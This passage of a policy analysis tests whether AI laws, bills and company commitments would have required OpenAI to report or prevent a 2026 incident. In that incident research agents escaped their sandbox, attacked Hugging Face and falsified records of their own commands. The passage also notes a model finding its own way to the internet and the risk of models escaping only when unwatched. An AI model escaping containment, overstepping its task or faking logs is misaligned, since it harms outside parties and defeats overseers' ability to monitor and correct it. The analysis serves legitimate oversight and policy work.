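If every law, bill and company commitment described so far had bound OpenAI in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have been the only one likely to make the company report the breach to a government. The measures most likely to have prevented the breach are ones OpenAI promised afterwards, and nobody outside the company can enforce those promises.

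The table answers five questions about each version of the duty. It treats bills, laws not yet in force, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, as if they had applied in July. It assumes that OpenAI's research model used enough computing power to pass each law's threshold. A dagger (†) marks an answer that depends on interpretation.

| Version of the duty | OpenAI covered? | Unreleased research model covered? | Reportable incident? | Required a step that might have prevented or shortened the breach? | Sanction |
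|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as of July | Yes | Only at the Critical level | No | No | None |
| OpenAI's commitments since July | Yes | Yes | No deadline for telling outsiders | Yes: one compromised service must not open the internet | None |
| White House Accord | Yes | In training; tests not named† | No | Controls against unintended hacking, but no set method | None |
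| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Apparently not, though GPT-5.6 Sol was† | Possibly, for Sol† | Possibly, for Sol† | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Probably not† | Only if OpenAI's framework promised one† | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Probably not† | As in California†; Illinois adds a yearly audit | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
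| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Probably† | Possibly, through federal rules or the verifier† | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Yes | Apparently† | Probably not† | Possibly, through an evaluator† | Not public |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably† | Unclear† | Probably not† | No | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
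| Stop Rogue AI Act | Voluntary standards only | Not bound | No | Only if OpenAI chose to follow them | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes | Apparently† | No | Reasonable safeguards, judged afterwards† | Civil and criminal liability |
| Senate duty of care, under negotiation | Yes | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly, if the commerce secretary had asked for proof | Not settled |
| Existing negligence law | Yes | Yes | No | Reasonable care, judged afterwards† | Damages, if the state allows claims for financial loss† |

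### What the state definitions leave out

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the breach and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the only other kind is a model deceiving its developer.

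Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques in a test that wasn't designed to elicit them. They considered the last requirement, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody, cost little and fell far short of the mass harm the laws describe.

They wrote in July, when the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, METR reported that some agents had falsified records of their own commands. This finding makes deception easier to prove, provided a test's automated scorer counts as one of the developer's controls. It is weaker evidence of a higher catastrophic risk, because a few faked log entries reveal little about how likely a disaster is.

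California's attorney general could reply that the episode should be judged as a whole. The agents coordinated an attack that they recognised as outside their task. The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, so a court might accept that the breach demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. But a company with 15 days to decide whether to report the breach would have had good grounds not to.

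KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason for the same result: California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the exclusion covers only deception in a test meant to provoke deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking skill.

Two federal proposals may have the same gap. Anthropic's draft would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today, and Baker Botts says the draft borrows language from California's laws. If it borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident, the breach would probably not qualify, but the draft is private and may contain a broader definition. OpenAI's June blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute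 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### Loss of control in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act requires a report on any "loss of control" but doesn't define the term or set a minimum level of harm. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute post by a non-lawyer, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox. In the July breach, the agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI knew, so the argument that a developer still controls any model it can shut down would be weak in that case.

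The bill's wording suggests that "loss of control" covers internal incidents. The definition of an incident in the U.S. House of Representatives text leaves out the word "deployed", and a developer's report must state whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI might also argue that the phrase concerns only released models, since the bill's clause on state laws refers to loss of control "over a deployed model". The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan uses "loss of control" without explaining it.

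### The testing exception in the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) raises but does not answer the question of whether the bill would cover an incident that began in an internal test.

The best argument that it would comes from the bill's definition of red-teaming. The US House of Representatives text defines red-teaming as testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find faults. Once the agents reached the internet, nobody controlled their environment, so the attack on Hugging Face did not meet that definition.

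OpenAI could then rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Red-teaming is structured testing that meets those three conditions, so "other" structured testing must fail at least one of them. A test that is no longer confined to its controlled environment fits that description, so the breach probably falls within the exception.

However, the exception doesn't mention training. On 13 May, an agent escaped onto Hugging Face's systems during a training run. An OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access by about 26 May. If this counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, four weeks before the July test.

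The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so whether the May escape counts depends on what "goal" means. OpenAI could argue that its agents pursued the intended goal of completing their task but used a forbidden method. However, several of the bill's examples, such as subverting a monitor or disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, concern an agent's methods, which suggests that the escape would count.

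All of this assumes that the bill covers research models and that its revenue test combines the revenue from a company's systems. If the test applies to each system separately, GPT-5.6 Sol might have been too new to have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### Models that only the developer uses

About 35 of the 700 attacking agents (5%) ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the EU market. For those agents, EU law might have required OpenAI to report the attack within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the duty to mitigate systemic risk might have required a better sandbox. OpenAI could object that the agents ran on internal copies with their safeguards off, not on the product it sells.

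The Commission could also try to apply Article 55 to the research model, because the article covers risks from developing a model. It would have to treat the research model as a stage in developing OpenAI's products, even though the company says it never planned to release that model.

Other texts are less clear about whether they cover internal testing. The White House Accord refers to training and deployment, and a signatory could argue that a test is neither, although testing a model under development is arguably part of training it. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". That clause covers internal use, but the draft's safety duties may not. The AI Agent Accountability Act appears to apply whether or not a developer has released its agent, but a court might limit it to companies that supply agents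 to others.

### What might have changed the outcome

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack came between about 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the package server, and 7 July, when testing resumed. No law or bill in the table would have expressly required OpenAI, before resuming tests, to find out why the agents had left their scope.

#### Reports and orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the server break-in, until about 8 July. That was three days before the agents took internal credentials from Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

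Even the earlier report might not have helped, because those in charge at OpenAI did not yet understand the message board and would probably have described a compromised server. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the official receiving a report would have no duty to escalate it. Only a licensed verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. If OpenAI had owed a report on 8 July and sent it on 20 July, the maximum penalty would have been $12 million.

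The AI Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to be able to stop the run, but staff could already do so on 27 June and chose not to. Reuters reports that negotiators in the Senate talks have discussed using federal courts to block the release of unsafe models, but that would not have stopped this model because OpenAI never planned to release it.

#### Frameworks and verifiers

Whether OpenAI met California's version of the duty depends partly on whether the July test was one of the "some cases" in which its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal models. The attorney general could argue that it was. But if the framework contained no commitment to a particular measure for research tests, OpenAI did not violate it.

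The FRONTIER Act could have done more. Federal rules might have required isolated tests, and a verifier might have found that one package server was the only barrier to the internet. METR and Redwood found comparable gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in about three weeks. On a narrower reading of the Act, the rules and the verifier would deal only with catastrophic risk, and neither would have covered that server. An evaluator under Anthropic's draft might have missed the weakness for the same reason, or because its visits are periodic.

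#### Liability

A court applying negligence law, or the "reasonable safeguards" test in the AI Agent Accountability Act, would probably focus on the restart, because running the same kind of agent through the same server after two months of warnings looks careless. OpenAI could respond that it had repaired the server first, which was a sensible response to an ordinary break-in.

Hugging Face might still recover little because many states limit claims for purely financial loss, although a court could treat its compromised servers as damaged property. Intent is the legal difference between this breach and the same intrusion by a foreign state, which Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions.

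### Common features and disagreements

Most of the binding AI laws and bills apply only above a certain size, measured by computing power, revenue or spending. OpenAI is well above these thresholds, but an outside firm that tests models for it might not be. The escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed happened in tests run by outside firms.

The reporting duties also depend on what the developer knows and chooses to tell. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 also requires recurring reports on internal use. Those might have mentioned the May escapes, but OpenAI would have written the reports itself.

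The bills differ in how far officials could check such accounts. The FRONTIER Act would not give subpoena power to the office that receives incident reports, but the office could order an extra assessment by a verifier with access to the company's records. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues that investigators also need a basis in statute. It cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had neither a basis in statute nor subpoena power. The government dissolved the board in January 2025, during an investigation.

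The versions differ most on who may stop a model and when. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and Anthropic's draft gives it to a judge. Both require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security act with no minimum harm, but only after an incident that the testing exception doesn't exclude. SB 53 gives California no power to halt a model.

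The versions of the duty also differ in who judges the safeguards. California largely lets the developer set the standard, the FRONTIER Act adds a licensed verifier, and under liability law a court decides after the damage is done.

### Changes of wording and their cost to testing

Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find faults, and counting each instance as a federal incident would discourage them. The testing exception rightly tries to avoid this, but it is too broad because it excludes anything that happens during a test, including an attack on a company that never agreed to take part.

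Congress could limit the exemption to conduct that stays within "systems the tester owns or has permission to use". Simulated networks and bait systems would remain exempt, but the attack on Hugging Face would not. For example, KQED reports that in an April test, a researcher challenged Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found its own way to the wider internet. The exemption would cover the break-out, because the researcher had asked for it, but not any unauthorised action on an outside system.

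This wording would miss the takeover of the package server, because OpenAI owned the server. A stricter version could exempt only what the agent itself had permission to do, but it would produce many more reports. A reasonable compromise is to require a prompt report when an agent enters an outsider's system, and a periodic summary of escapes that stay inside the company. Requiring one report per test series would also reduce the number of reports, from ten to one for the AI Security Institute's July tests.

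The other gaps need different changes.

| Gap | Change of wording | Cost to legitimate testing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover research models | Apply it to every qualifying system a covered company "develops, operates or uses" | Research teams must connect experiments to a central stop |
| EU rules appear to exclude prototypes | Extend incident and mitigation duties to large prototypes used by companies already covered | More paperwork for early experiments |
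| State definitions require harm or deception | Add a model's unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not harm follows | Some harmless mistakes become reportable |
| The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control | Include unauthorised action on an outside system, even if the developer can still shut the model down | The same |
| A framework can leave out tests | Require a written scope for each test, and a recorded cause before any restart after an escape | Delays to tests, including some needed before a release |
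| Reporting deadlines begin only when the developer knows | Require monitoring of all agent training and tests | Roughly 20% more computing cost, on OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring |
| Commerce can order a halt only for catastrophic risk | Allow a seven-day pause of one type of test after an escape, with a quick appeal | An official could interrupt useful research on weak evidence |

According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI asked California on 22 August to extend SB 53 to cover monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Monitoring would allow earlier detection, but the July breach would still not clearly be reportable unless California also changed its definition of an incident.

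Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden of reporting by letting a developer send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the incident. They also suggest requiring less in each report when more kinds of events must be reported. They warn that if a duty to report begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment. The law therefore has to set a minimum amount of testing.

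Wider reporting could also affect how developers train their models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes might train a model not to attempt them, or might accidentally teach it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases. Aviation regulators encourage candour by usually not disciplining people who promptly report a near miss. A containment law could offer developers the same protection for escapes that stay inside their own systems. It should not protect them for intrusions into other people's systems, or a developer could avoid a penalty for an attack like July's by reporting it quickly.
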